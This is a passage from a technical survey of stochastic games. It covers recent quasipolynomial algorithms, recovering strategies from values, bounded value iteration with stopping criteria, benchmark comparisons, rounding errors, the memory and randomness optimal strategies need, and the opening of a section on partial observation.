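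OpenAI reached quasipolynomial time by a different route. On 6 October 2026 it published hundreds of papers by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Some of the papers give quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games, with and without chance, and for games that combine a mean-payoff objective with a parity objective. The algorithm for mean-payoff games with chance also covers simple stochastic games.

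Like strategy improvement, these algorithms rely on the fact that raising the number at one vertex never lowers the number at another. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm doesn't need this property, as long as the update shrinks distances.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of OpenAI's results have computer-checked proofs in the language Lean. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the collection and repaired fourteen. The *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes a warning from the repository that some results without a Lean proof could have issues. The quasipolynomial bound for simple stochastic games doesn't depend on the collection, because Soleymani and Farina proved it separately. They wrote their paper themselves, after using AI for several months to explore ideas.

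Calude and colleagues gave the first quasipolynomial-time algorithm for parity games in 2017. It keeps a short record of about $\log n$ priorities from the play and updates it at every move. The record fills up only if the play has gone round a cycle that is good for one player. With $d$ priorities there are about $d^{\log n}$ possible records, so an algorithm can add them to the graph and solve a much simpler game. This works because the lowest priority on a cycle overrides all the others, whereas in a mean-payoff game every weight on the cycle counts. Nathanaël Fijalkow, Paweł Gawrychowski and Pierre Ohlmann proved in 2020 that the structures behind the parity algorithms, once adapted to mean-payoff games, grow like $n$ to a power proportional to the number of different weights. The fixed-point method keeps no record of the play, so this obstacle does not affect it.

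### Values without strategies

The fixed-point algorithm returns numbers, so the agent needs a way to get moves from them. For a simple stochastic game, Andersson and Miltersen's linear-time method turns exact values into optimal strategies. In a discounted game, the agent can pick the move that attains the maximum in its value equation.

Mean-payoff games are different, as the example of the robot with three vertices shows. The value is 3 at *idle*, *pending* and *served*, so at *pending*, waiting and serving both lead to a vertex of value 3. The agent therefore can't tell from the values alone that it should serve, although waiting forever gives an average of −9.

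*Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* proves this observation. Its reduction converts any mean-payoff game, without solving it, into one where every vertex has the original game's highest value. Another construction reverses the sign of every value, and a third averages two games. Averaging a converted game with its negative produces a game in which every value is known to be 0, so knowing the values does not help find optimal strategies. An algorithm that could find optimal strategies in such games could solve the original game after polynomially many calls. The problem remains hard even when one player's optimal strategy is given and only the other's must be found, because a best response to an optimal strategy need not be optimal.

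A second number at each vertex, its bias, solves the problem. The bias measures the temporary advantage of starting there, beyond the long-run average. For the robot, the biases are 0 at *idle*, 12 at *pending* and 24 at *served*. Each move out of *pending* has weight −9, which is 12 below the average of 3. Adding the bias of the next vertex gives $-12+24=12$ for serving and $-12+12=0$ for waiting, so the agent should serve.

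An auditor who receives a company's claim about a robot needs a strategy to check, because a correct list of mean-payoff values contains neither a controller nor a proof. The auditor could check that each value equals the best successor's value for the player who moves, but a list with 7 at every vertex would also pass that test. A company that solves the discounted version of the game can get a strategy from the values. In the robot's discounted game, *served* is worth 3.0082 and *pending* 3.0041, so the agent should serve.

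### What remains open

Published sources disagreed in November 2026 about whether a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games was known. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, still call finding one a major open problem. Kalai's list of 28 November includes such an algorithm, which puts the threshold question in P.

That algorithm does not settle the fixed-point problem, because the reductions only turn games into contractions. Soleymani and Farina call finding an algorithm polynomial in $d$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and $\log(1/\gamma)$ a central open problem. Such an algorithm would also approximate the values of Shapley's discounted games, in which the players move simultaneously. Their own algorithm does this in quasipolynomial time.

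Simultaneous moves are even harder to handle without discounting. Asadi and Chatterjee note that approximating a long-run average may require a discount factor doubly exponentially close to 1. Even the number of digits in $\gamma$ is exponential, so the fixed-point algorithm's quasipolynomial bound no longer holds. They prove that approximate values of these games still have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. Earlier methods relied on guessing nearly optimal strategies, some of whose probabilities are too small to write out in full.

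A fast algorithm for turn-based games does not settle whether P equals NP, because it does not make the NP-complete problems any easier. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* still described the question as open on 3 December 2026.

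## Value iteration with bounds that tell you when to stop

Programs that verify games in practice mostly use value iteration, which starts with a guess at every vertex and applies the value equations repeatedly. Each round takes little computation, and the numbers converge to the values, but it is hard to know when they are close enough. In 2018, Eisentraut and colleagues published the first practical way to tell for simple stochastic games. Their method adds a second list of numbers that approaches the values from above.

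### A small change can hide a large error

Value iteration from below starts with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. After $k$ rounds, $L(v)$ is the highest probability of reaching the goal within $k$ moves that the agent can guarantee from $v$, so it rises towards the value of $v$ and never exceeds it.

Many tools stop when the numbers barely change from one round to the next. Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege designed Markov chains on which this test fails badly. In one such chain, the token goes from the start to a good arm with probability 0.9 and to a bad arm with probability 0.1. Each arm has 19 vertices, and at each vertex a fair coin sends the token one step further or back to the start, so the token needs 19 heads in a row to reach the end. The good arm ends in success and the bad arm in failure. The token eventually gets through one of them, so the probability of success is exactly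 0.9.

An attempt gets through with probability $2^{-19}$ and takes about three moves, so the numbers rise very slowly:

| When value iteration stops | Rounds | Answer at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No number changes by more than $10^{-6}$ | 21 | 0.0000017 |
| No number changes by more than one part in a million | about 770,000 | 0.35 |
| The error is below $10^{-6}$ | about 22 million | 0.899999 |

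Eisentraut and colleagues ran PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, on a 41-state chain of this kind. It returned 0.35 instead of 0.9 and gave no warning.

Adding one vertex to each arm doubles the number of rounds needed. With 61 states, an answer within $10^{-6}$ takes about 22 billion rounds. In any game, an exponential number of rounds brings the lower bound close enough to round it to the exact value, but a tool that always ran that long would be useless even on small games.

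### Adding an upper bound

Bounded value iteration also keeps an upper bound $U(v)$, which starts at 0 for vertices with no path to the goal and at 1 for all others. Each round updates it with the same equations. The true value always lies between $L$ and $U$, so the algorithm can stop when the two are close at the starting vertex. It can also be interrupted earlier, and the gap then bounds the error. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) points out that if the bounds are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, their midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of the value.

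In the example game, the upper bound gets stuck. If we count each gamble as a single move worth 1/2 or 3/4, the bounds are:

| Round | $L(a)$ | $L(e)$ | $U(a)$ | $U(e)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The lower bound is correct after two rounds, but the upper bound stays at 3/4 forever because the vertices *a* and *e* form an end component, and each takes its upper bound from the other. These upper bounds are one of the false solutions of the value equations.

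End components don't always cause trouble. If the environment's gamble at *e* succeeded with probability 1/4 instead of 3/4, the environment would rather take it than send play back. Both bounds would then reach 1/2 at *a* and 1/4 at *e* within two rounds. Eisentraut and colleagues prove that the upper bound can get stuck only if some end component has an exit for the agent that is worth less than every exit for the environment. An exit is a move that can lead out of the component, and a missing exit counts as 0 for the agent and 1 for the environment. In the original example, the agent's exit is worth 1/2 and the environment's is worth 3/4.

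### Lowering the bound to the best exit

If play stays in an end component without the goal, the agent fails. The environment can refuse to leave, so the agent cannot do better than its own best exit. The algorithm can therefore lower the upper bound of every vertex in the component to the upper bound of that exit. Eisentraut and colleagues call this deflating.

The remedy is even simpler in an MDP. The agent makes all the choices, so it can reach an end component's best exit with certainty from any vertex in the component. All the component's vertices therefore have the same value, and a program can merge them into one before it starts iterating.

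Merging fails in games because the environment can block the way to an exit. Suppose the environment owns vertex *p* and can move to *q* or *r*, which belong to the agent. From either of these, the agent can return to *p* or take a gamble, which succeeds with probability 0.3 at *q* and 0.6 at *r*. The three vertices form an end component, but *r* has value 0.6 while *p* and *q* have value 0.3, because the environment never moves to *r*. Merging them would give all three the value 0.6. Lowering all the upper bounds to 0.6 would be correct but not enough, because further updates would compute the bounds at *p* and *q* from each other and leave both at 0.6.

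The algorithm has to find the smaller trap, *p* and *q*, which depends on which exit is worse. It usually doesn't know this in advance, because an exit may lead into a large part of the game that it has not solved yet. It therefore guesses from the current lower bounds:

1. Update $L$ and $U$ with the value equations.
2. At each environment vertex, keep only the moves with the lowest $L$.
3. Find the largest end components of the remaining graph.
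4. In each of them, find the agent's exit with the highest $U$, and lower every larger upper bound to that number. If the agent has no exit, use 0.
5. Stop if $U-L$ is small enough at the starting vertex. Otherwise, repeat.

In the example with three vertices, the first update gives $L(q)=0.3$ and $L(r)=0.6$. Step 2 discards the environment's move to *r*, step 3 finds the trap formed by *p* and *q*, and step 4 lowers their upper bounds to 0.3. In the next round, the upper bound of *r* falls to 0.6. In the original example game, the same procedure finds *a* and *e* in the first round and lowers both upper bounds to 1/2, which is what the agent's gamble is worth.

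A wrong guess does no harm, because the agent's best exit limits the value of any end component. Merging vertices after a wrong guess, however, could permanently change the game. If two exits have equal values, their bounds might never prove it, so an algorithm that merged vertices only when certain might never merge them.

### Why the two bounds meet

The lower bound $L$ converges to the true value $V$. Suppose the upper bound converges to a limit $U^*$ that exceeds $V$ at some vertex. Let $d$ be the largest value of $U^* - V$ at any vertex, and let $X$ be the set of vertices where the difference equals $d$.

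A move that may leave $X$ has an average excess smaller than $d$. Consider the vertex where such a move is made. If the move belongs to the agent, its upper bound is below $U^*$ at that vertex, so $U^*$ there must come from a move that stays in $X$. If the move belongs to the environment, its true value is above $V$ at that vertex, so the environment has a better move that stays in $X$. Therefore $X$ contains an end component where the environment does better by staying, and all exits from that component lead out of $X$.

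Once $L$ is accurate enough, step 2 discards the environment's moves that leave this component, and step 3 finds the component or part of it. Step 4 then lowers some upper bound below $U^*$, which is impossible if $U^*$ is the limit. The upper bound therefore converges to $V$ as well, and the algorithm stops for any $\varepsilon>0$.

The bounds also give both players strategies that are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from the starting vertex. The environment can choose moves with the lowest $U$. The agent can choose moves with the highest $L$ if it breaks ties by searching backwards from the goal, so that it makes progress.

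### Guessing, sorting and sampling

Deflation requires searching for end components, which can take longer than the updates. In one game with 34,954 states, Eisentraut and colleagues found that deflating every round took more than 15 minutes, while deflating every tenth round took about two minutes. Several variants reduce the work further.

The optimistic method, which Arnd Hartmanns and Benjamin Kaminski introduced for MDPs in 2020, runs value iteration from below and then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result. It tests the guess by updating it. If no number rises, the guess is a valid upper bound, because the lower bounds start below it and no later update can lift them above it. In the example game, adding 0.01 to the lower bounds gives 0.51 at both vertices. An update leaves both unchanged, which shows that the value is at most 0.51 without a search for the end component.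 On the 41-state chain, a guess slightly above 0.35 fails because the update raises the number at the start. *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the method to games.

The topological method splits the graph into groups of vertices that can all reach one another, and solves the groups one at a time, working backwards from the sinks. This saves work if the graph has many small groups, but each group's values are affected by errors in the groups it can reach.

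In 2020, Phalakarn, Hasuo and two colleagues replaced the search for end components with a widest-path computation. Their algorithm discards the environment's inferior moves and labels each remaining move with its upper bound. The width of a path to the goal is the smallest label on it, and the new upper bound of a vertex is the width of its widest path. In the example game, every path from *a* or *e* to the goal uses the 1/2 gamble, so both upper bounds fall to 1/2. Going round the loop doesn't raise them, because only paths that reach the goal count.

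Very large models may not fit into memory, so Eisentraut and colleagues also give a version that simulates plays from the starting vertex. The agent picks the move with the highest upper bound, and the environment picks the one with the lowest lower bound. After each play, the algorithm updates only the vertices on the path, from last to first, and deflates if the play got stuck. It can skip parts of the graph that cannot affect the answer. In an MDP of the FireWire communication protocol with 10.5 million states, it visited 751 of them and took 5 seconds instead of 418. However, it did not finish within 15 minutes on a game with 96,666 states that the ordinary bounded method solved in 14 seconds.

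### Other goals and simultaneous moves

If the agent has to stay in a safe region forever instead of reaching a goal, its value is the greatest solution of the value equations. The bounds then swap roles, and the lower bound can get stuck. In 2023, Jan Křetínský, Tobias Meggendorfer and Maximilian Weininger gave stopping criteria for games with total rewards and mean payoffs.

Stochastic parity games are harder because their value can be neither the least nor the greatest solution. Phalakarn and Hasuo give the first bounded value iteration for them. Alongside the usual updates, their algorithm computes where each player can win with probability 1 in smaller games, which change as the bounds improve. A player should not stay where the opponent is certain to win, so the algorithm adjusts the bounds there. Phalakarn and Hasuo prove that the bounds converge and work through an example, but report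 no benchmarks. Earlier methods for these games use strategy improvement and spend much of their time solving MDPs.

If the players move simultaneously, the agent may have to randomise, and step 2 no longer finds the right traps. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gives the first sound stopping rule for this case. The rule finds components whose upper bounds are too high and repeatedly lowers those bounds to the best value the agent can obtain on leaving the component. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) still judges convergence by the relative change between rounds, which it describes as typical. For simple stochastic games whose probabilities must be estimated from samples, *Computing Fixpoints of Learned Functions* (2026) proves that a damped form of value iteration converges.

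### What determines the number of rounds

An upper bound shows when to stop but doesn't make the numbers converge faster. For stopping games, the older estimate of the number of rounds depends on the chance that play ends within $n$ moves, where $n$ is the number of vertices. Chatterjee and colleagues replaced it with one that depends on how fast the chance of still being in play shrinks in the long run. If this chance eventually falls by a factor of $\gamma$ per move under the slowest pair of positional strategies, the number of rounds needed to recover the exact values is at most proportional to

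$$\frac{n}{1-\gamma}\log(2D),$$

where $D$ is the largest denominator of any probability. The number $1-\gamma$ is the spectral gap.

The difference can be enormous. Suppose 50 vertices stand in a row, and at each one a fair coin decides whether the token stays or moves on. Play ends after the last vertex. The token usually finishes in about 100 moves, but it finishes in 50 only if every toss moves it on, which has probability $2^{-50}$. Because this probability is so small, the older estimate has a factor above $10^{16}$ where the new one has $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 here because $\gamma=1/2$.

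The 41-state chain is slow by either measure. Tails sends the token back to the start, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is about 1.6 million. This number doubles whenever the arms grow by one vertex, so value iteration still takes exponential time in the worst case. Chatterjee and colleagues use the same gap, $1-\gamma$, to show that strategy improvement takes $O\bigl(\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\bigr)$ rounds in a stopping game with $m$ available moves, so strategy improvement is fast if the gap is large.

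### Which method works best in practice

*Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games* (Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues, 2022) tested value iteration, strategy improvement and quadratic programming on 34 models with 19 to 480,464 states. Some models came from the PRISM-games collection, and others were designed to be difficult. Each method had 15 minutes per model.

Quadratic programming gives each vertex $v$ an unknown $x_v$, which must be at least as large as every option at an agent vertex and at most as large as every option at an environment vertex. It then minimises the sum of the products

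$$(x_v-x_u)(x_v-x_w)$$

over all player vertices $v$ with successors $u$ and $w$. No product can be negative, and a product is 0 only if $x_v$ equals one of its options. A sum of 0 therefore means that the numbers satisfy the value equations. End components need additional constraints to exclude false solutions. A higher-order version allows more than two factors, so that a vertex can have more than two moves.

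Bounded value iteration solved 30 of the 34 models, and strategy improvement solved 31. Quadratic programming in its original form, which first turns the game into a stopping game with fair coins, solved only three. An improved form solved 19 with one commercial solver, Gurobi, but only seven with another, CPLEX. The table gives some of the times in seconds, with a dash where a method ran out of time. Bounded value iteration deflated every 100 rounds, and the higher-order program used the topological method.

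| Model | States | Bounded value iteration | Strategy improvement | Higher-order program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 15×15 grid, first property | 480,464 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot on a 15×15 grid, second property | 480,464 | – | 797 | – |
| Two investors | 172,240 | 13 | 38 | 20 |
| Chain of 1,000 small end components | 3,002 | 151 | 56 | 4 |
| One large end component | 20,003 | 226 | – | – |
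| Haddad and Monmege's chain | 61 | – | – | wrong answer |

The structure of a model matters more than its size. Value iteration did well on the large end component, where long rows of vertices contain no random loops. The higher-order program could not handle even a component with 201 states, because its constraints must cover every pair of strategies inside the component. Among the methods with a guarantee, only strategy improvement solved the second robot problem. Solving the chain of 1,000 components one at a time reduced strategy improvement's time on it from 56 seconds to 3.

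Value iteration without an upper bound finished on every model, but three of its answers were wrong by more than 0.1. Adding the upper bound usually took little extra time. Unlike Eisentraut and colleagues, Křetínský and colleagues found no model on which simulation was much faster than ordinary bounded value iteration. They suggest this may be partly because they ran the simulations in an older version of PRISM-games.

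### Errors from rounding

Computers usually store numbers with about 16 significant digits. Rounding can therefore push a lower bound slightly above the true value, or an upper bound below it, even if the algorithm is correct. Small probabilities make this worse. In the comparison, quadratic programming solved the 61-state chain but gave a wrong answer when the chain's arms were one vertex longer. Topological value iteration stopped making progress on a chain of 100 small end components. Errors carried over from each component to the next, and by the fifteenth, the improvement per round was too small for the computer to represent.

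Strategy improvement also failed on the 61-state chain, although it is exact in theory and the chain has no choices to improve. PRISM used value iteration to solve the Markov chain that remains after both players fix their strategies. Solving the chain's linear equations directly would have avoided the problem.

One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds then remain valid, though rounding may keep them from meeting. In 2022 Hartmanns showed how to round this way with the rounding modes of ordinary processors.

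Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding. *Max-Policy Iteration, Revisited* (2026) gives a form of strategy improvement that finds the least solution of equations with maxima and minima by solving a series of linear systems in rational numbers. On the 41-state chain, a single system gives exactly 9/10. The fractions can become very long in large games, so it may take less computation to find the bounds with ordinary arithmetic and use fractions only for a final check. For an upper bound, the optimistic method's test is enough for this check. For a lower bound, one can check the agent's strategy as an auditor would.

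## How much memory and randomness an optimal strategy needs

A player can play a simple stochastic game optimally using a table with one move per vertex. The same is true of parity, discounted and mean-payoff games if the players take turns and see everything. Other objectives require memory, and simultaneous moves require randomness, sometimes with probabilities too small to write out in full.

### Why one fixed move per vertex is enough

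Choosing between two moves by coin toss gives the agent the average of their results, so the better move alone does at least as well. The coin toss also doesn't hide the agent's move, because the environment sees where the token went before it replies.

Memory is harder to rule out. In 2005, Hugo Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka showed that in games without chance, neither player needs memory on any finite graph exactly when the objective has two properties from both players' points of view. Monotony means that putting the same opening in front of two plays never reverses their ranking. Selectivity means that interleaving pieces of two plays never produces a play better than both. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) explains the result informally.

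The idea of the proof is to fix the agent's move at one vertex at a time. Suppose the agent has two moves at a vertex *v*, left and right, and uses both. If we cut the play at every visit to *v*, we can join the pieces that begin with left into one play and those that begin with right into another. The environment can answer each of these plays as if the other move did not exist, so neither gives the agent a better result than the better of the two games with only one move at *v*. By selectivity, the original play doesn't either. The agent can therefore always take the better move at *v*, and the same argument applies to the next vertex.

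For all the objectives covered so far, interleaving two plays gives a result no better than the better of the two. The combined play has a long-run average no higher than the better play's, its lowest recurring priority comes from one of the two, and it reaches the goal only if one of them does. In discounted games, the value equations give a positional strategy directly.

*Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (Dantam and Mayr, 2026) cites a theorem that if each player has an optimal positional strategy in every MDP, both have one in every two-player stochastic game, so it is enough to study each player alone against chance. For parity objectives, *Quantitative Analysis of $\omega$-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) extends the result to an environment that chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set.

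By the theorem, some positional strategy is optimal, but a strategy that chooses a move of maximal value at each vertex may not be. In the example game, the agent that always moves to *e* chooses such moves and can circle forever. Suppose the agent instead moves to *e* with probability $p$ at each visit and otherwise takes the gamble. This guarantees 1/2 for every $p$ below 1, because an environment that keeps returning the token only delays the gamble, but at $p=1$ the guarantee drops to 0. With $p=0.99$, the agent also gets 0.7475 against an environment that always sends play on.

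### Which objectives need no memory

Suppose a finite set of colours labels the moves of a game, and the objective depends only on the infinite sequence of colours, not on any finite opening. Thomas Colcombet and Damian Niwiński proved in 2006 that if neither player ever needs memory for such an objective, on finite or infinite graphs, then some assignment of priorities to the colours makes it a parity objective. Mean-payoff objectives are not a counterexample, because they can require memory on infinite graphs.

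The answer changes if the colours label vertices instead of edges. Berthon and Le Roux (2026), in *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices*, consider the objective of eventually alternating between *a* and *b* forever. With coloured edges, an agent at a single vertex with two loops, one of each colour, has to remember which loop it took last. With coloured vertices, the agent can see the last colour at its current vertex. They prove that the objectives that need no memory with coloured vertices are the parity objectives on pairs of consecutive colours. In the example, *aa* and *bb* get priority 1, and *ab* and *ba* get priority 2. To test whether an objective needs memory, it is enough to check one-player games in which only one vertex offers a choice.

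In verification, often only the agent's strategy has to be simple enough to build. In 2024, Antonio Casares and Pierre Ohlmann characterised the ω-regular objectives for which the agent needs no memory, even if the environment needs it.

### Conditions that require memory

Suppose a robot in a corridor must visit both the ward and the pharmacy infinitely often. Without randomness, it has to remember where it went last. Randour gives a game with this structure in which one bit of memory is enough. A robot that tosses a coin each time also succeeds with probability 1, so randomness can sometimes replace memory.

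A Streett condition takes several pairs of events and requires that whenever the first event of a pair (say, a request) recurs forever, the second (a grant) does too. A Muller condition lists which sets of colours may be the ones that recur forever. A strategy for either can remember the order in which the colours last appeared, a record that Yuri Gurevich and Leo Harrington introduced in 1982. Adding this record to the graph turns the condition into a parity condition, for which a positional strategy is enough. Ten colours have 3,628,800 possible orders. In 1997, Stefan Dziembowski, Marcin Jurdziński and Igor Walukiewicz showed that the memory needed must sometimes grow factorially with the number of colours.

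Combining a parity condition with a mean payoff can require infinite memory, even without an opponent. Suppose a robot must recharge infinitely often, each recharge gives a reward of −1, every other move gives 0, and the long-run average must be at least 0. The robot can recharge at moves 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million moves it has recharged 20 times, an average reward of −0.00002 per move, and the average tends to 0. A robot with finite memory that keeps recharging does so at a positive long-run rate, so its long-run average is below 0.

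This difficulty disappears if the average must be strictly above 0. Dantam and Mayr prove that a randomising agent then needs at most as many memory states as there are even priorities, and sometimes needs that many. An agent that doesn't randomise can need exponentially many, even when there is no adversary, only chance. When an objective combines several mean payoffs, even a randomising agent can need exponential memory.

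### When both players move at once

*Concurrent Reachability Games*, by de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, describes a game in which the agent throws a snowball at one of two windows while the environment chooses which one to stand behind. In a single round, an agent that throws left with probability $p$ hits with probability $p$ or $1-p$, depending on the environment's choice, so the best it can guarantee is 1/2, at $p=1/2$. If the agent can throw again after every miss, it eventually hits with probability 1 by tossing a coin to choose the window each time. A deterministic agent guarantees nothing, because an environment that knows its strategy can always stand behind the other window.

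A second game has no optimal strategy. The agent is hiding behind a hill and wants to get home, and the environment has one snowball. In each round, the agent hides or runs while the environment waits or throws. The agent loses if it runs while the environment throws. It gets home if it runs while the environment waits, or hides while the environment throws. If the agent hides and the environment waits, they play another round.

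Suppose the agent runs with probability $\varepsilon>0$ in every round and the environment throws with probability $q$. The agent then loses with probability

$$\frac{\varepsilon q}{\varepsilon+q-\varepsilon q},$$

which is largest at $q=1$, where it equals $\varepsilon$.

| Chance of running in each round | Guaranteed chance of getting home | Average number of rounds if the environment never throws |
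|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1/100 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 0 | endless |

The value is 1, but no strategy attains it, even with memory. The environment can wait and throw in the first round in which the agent would run with positive probability. If there is no such round, the agent never gets home.

With a mean payoff, even getting close to the value can require infinite memory. In the Big Match, the environment picks heads or tails in every round while the agent decides whether to continue or stop. As long as it continues, the agent earns 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If it stops, it earns 1 forever if the environment picked tails that round and 0 forever if it picked heads. The value is 1/2, but Bertrand and colleagues show that no finite-memory strategy guarantees more than 0.

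To defeat such a strategy, the environment plays heads for a long time, with rare tails mixed in. By then, the agent has almost certainly either stopped, most likely on heads, or reached memory states from which it never stops. The environment then plays tails forever. Near-optimal strategies base the chance of stopping on a running score of past rounds, and this score can grow without limit.

### Patience and very small probabilities

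The patience of a strategy is the inverse of the smallest non-zero probability it uses. A deterministic strategy has patience 1, and running with probability 1/100 in the hill game gives patience 100. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, stack copies of the hill game to show how fast patience can grow. In the resulting game, Dante must climb seven terraces of Purgatory, guessing each day whether Lucifer has hidden a penny heads up or tails up. A correct guess takes him up one terrace. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace, and if he wrongly guesses tails, he loses the game.

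With one terrace, Dante can guarantee success with probability 3/4 by guessing tails with probability 1/4. With two, he can get the same guarantee by guessing tails with probability 1/16 on the first terrace and 1/5 on the second. If Lucifer always hides heads, Dante succeeds with probability $\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac45=\tfrac34$. If Lucifer hides heads on the first terrace and tails on the second, Dante's chance of success $x$ satisfies $x=\tfrac{15}{16}(\tfrac15+\tfrac45x)$, so $x=\tfrac34$.

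The first terrace needs a smaller risk because Dante may have to cross it many times. Each added terrace squares this strategy's smallest probability, which is 1/256 for three terraces and about $3\times10^{-39}$ for seven. Any strategy that guarantees Dante a 3/4 chance of escaping seven terraces has patience of at least $12^{32}$, or about $3\times10^{34}$, and lets Lucifer keep him in Purgatory for more than $10^{25}$ years on average. If he instead tosses a fair coin every day, he gets out within a week with probability 1/128.

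The environment can need equally small probabilities. In the original game, any strategy is optimal for the environment. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) presents a version in which a coin toss before each attempt decides which player has to climb, and both players need doubly exponential patience.

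Simultaneous games are easier if rewards are discounted, or if every state recurs whatever the players do. Games of the second kind are called ergodic. *The Complexity of Ergodic Games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2013) proves that near-optimal strategies in these games need only exponential patience, so their probabilities have polynomially many digits.

| Game and objective | Memory states that are enough for the agent | Randomness |
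|---|---|---|
| Turn-based: reachability, parity, discounted, mean payoff | 1 | none |
| Turn-based: Streett with $k$ pairs, or Muller with $k$ colours | $k!$ | none |
| Turn-based: parity and mean payoff above 0 | number of even priorities | saves exponential memory |
| Turn-based: parity and mean payoff at least 0 | infinitely many | does not remove the need for memory |
| Simultaneous: discounted or ergodic | 1 | exponential patience |
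| Simultaneous: reachability (near-optimal) | 1 | doubly exponential patience |
| Simultaneous: mean payoff (near-optimal) | infinitely many | required |

Simultaneous reachability games can't rely on the usual certificate, because doubly exponential patience means that writing out the strategy's probabilities can take exponential space. Rounding those probabilities can also make the strategy fail. With eleven terraces, the strategy above needs a probability of $2^{-2048}$, which standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to 0. Dante would then never guess tails on the first terrace, and Lucifer could keep him there forever by always hiding tails.

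### Which environment strategies a verifier must search

A verifier may underestimate what the agent can guarantee if it considers too few strategies for the agent, and it may certify a false guarantee if it considers too few for the environment.

Suppose an agent in the window game alternates between throwing left and right, which takes one bit of memory. It eventually hits with probability 1 against any positional environment strategy, even a randomised one, so a verifier that searches only those strategies would report a guarantee of 1. But an environment with one bit of memory can always stand behind the other window, so the true guarantee is 0.

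The verifier can avoid this mistake by treating each combination of a vertex and one of the agent's memory states as a separate vertex. The agent's strategy is positional in this larger game, so the environment has an optimal reply that is deterministic and positional, as Hansen and colleagues note for reachability. In the example, the environment stands right when the memory state is "left" and left when it is "right".

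This method assumes that the environment can read the agent's memory. If the agent tosses its coin one round early and stores the result, an environment that can read the memory always escapes, while one that can't is hit with probability 1. The guarantee is therefore safe but possibly very pessimistic. Dantam and Mayr point out that when the agent has private random memory, the environment faces a partially observed MDP, which is a harder problem because the environment cannot see the full state.

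Sometimes no finite amount of memory is enough for the environment. In the hill game, de Alfaro and colleagues show that the agent can get home with probability 1 against any finite-memory strategy that it knows in advance. A verifier that checked only those strategies might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent can be certain of getting home. An environment that counts rounds can keep this probability below 1 by waiting in round $k$ with probability $2^{-1/2^k}$, which is about 0.71, 0.84 and 0.92 in the first three rounds. If the agent hides until the throw, there is a probability of 1/2 that the environment never throws and the agent hides forever. If the agent runs earlier, it risks being hit.

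The environment may need more memory than studying each player alone against chance suggests. The theorem that extends positional strategies from MDPs to games does not carry over to strategies that randomise. Dantam and Mayr construct an objective for which both players have optimal memoryless randomised strategies in every MDP, but one of them needs infinite memory in a two-player game without chance. If that player is the environment, a verifier that searches only memoryless strategies can certify a false guarantee.

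## When the agent sees only part of the state

In a simple stochastic game, both players always know where the token is, but real agents often see only part of the state. A robot's camera covers only part of a corridor, and a program cannot read another program's private variables. An agent that doesn't know which vertex it is at can't follow a table that lists one move per vertex. Even if the players take turns, the agent may need memory and randomness, and no algorithm can answer the threshold question in general.

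### Who sees what

An observation function maps each state to what a player sees of it. A player can't distinguish states with the same observation, so its strategy must make the same choice after any two histories that look the same to it. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), each player has its own observation function, and a player sees the full state if no two states give it the same observation. An MDP whose player sees only observations is called a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

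Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, distinguish three kinds of game:

- Only the agent is partly blind. This is the usual model for designing a controller with imperfect sensors, because it assumes the worst about what the environment knows.
- Only the environment is partly blind.
- Both are partly blind, like two programs that each have private variables.

### A trolley in one of two corridors

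Suppose the environment leaves a trolley in the left or the right corridor, and the robot then chooses a corridor and succeeds if it is free. A robot that can see the trolley always succeeds. If the trolley is hidden, any deterministic choice guarantees a success probability of 0, because the environment can block that corridor. Tossing a coin guarantees 1/2. The robot cannot guarantee more, because the environment can also toss a coin.

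| What the robot knows | Guarantee without randomness | Guarantee with randomness |
|---|---|---|
| The trolley's position | 1 | 1 |
| A sensor reading that is correct 80 per cent of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1/2 |

When the agent can't see the environment's last move, the two players are in effect moving at the same time. Randomness therefore helps here, as it did when the agent threw snowballs at two windows.

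As in that game, if the environment places the trolley again after every failure, repeated attempts raise the guarantee to 1 for a robot that tosses a coin each time, but not for a deterministic one. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) give a game of this kind in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* and point out that the environment has no deterministic strategy that always wins either. A robot that knew the trolley's next position would take the other corridor. So if neither player may randomise, the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first.

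### Keeping track of the possible states

A partly blind agent can keep a list of all the states the game could be in. Computer scientists call this set the agent's belief. If the current belief is $K$, the agent makes move $a$ and then sees observation $o$, the new belief is

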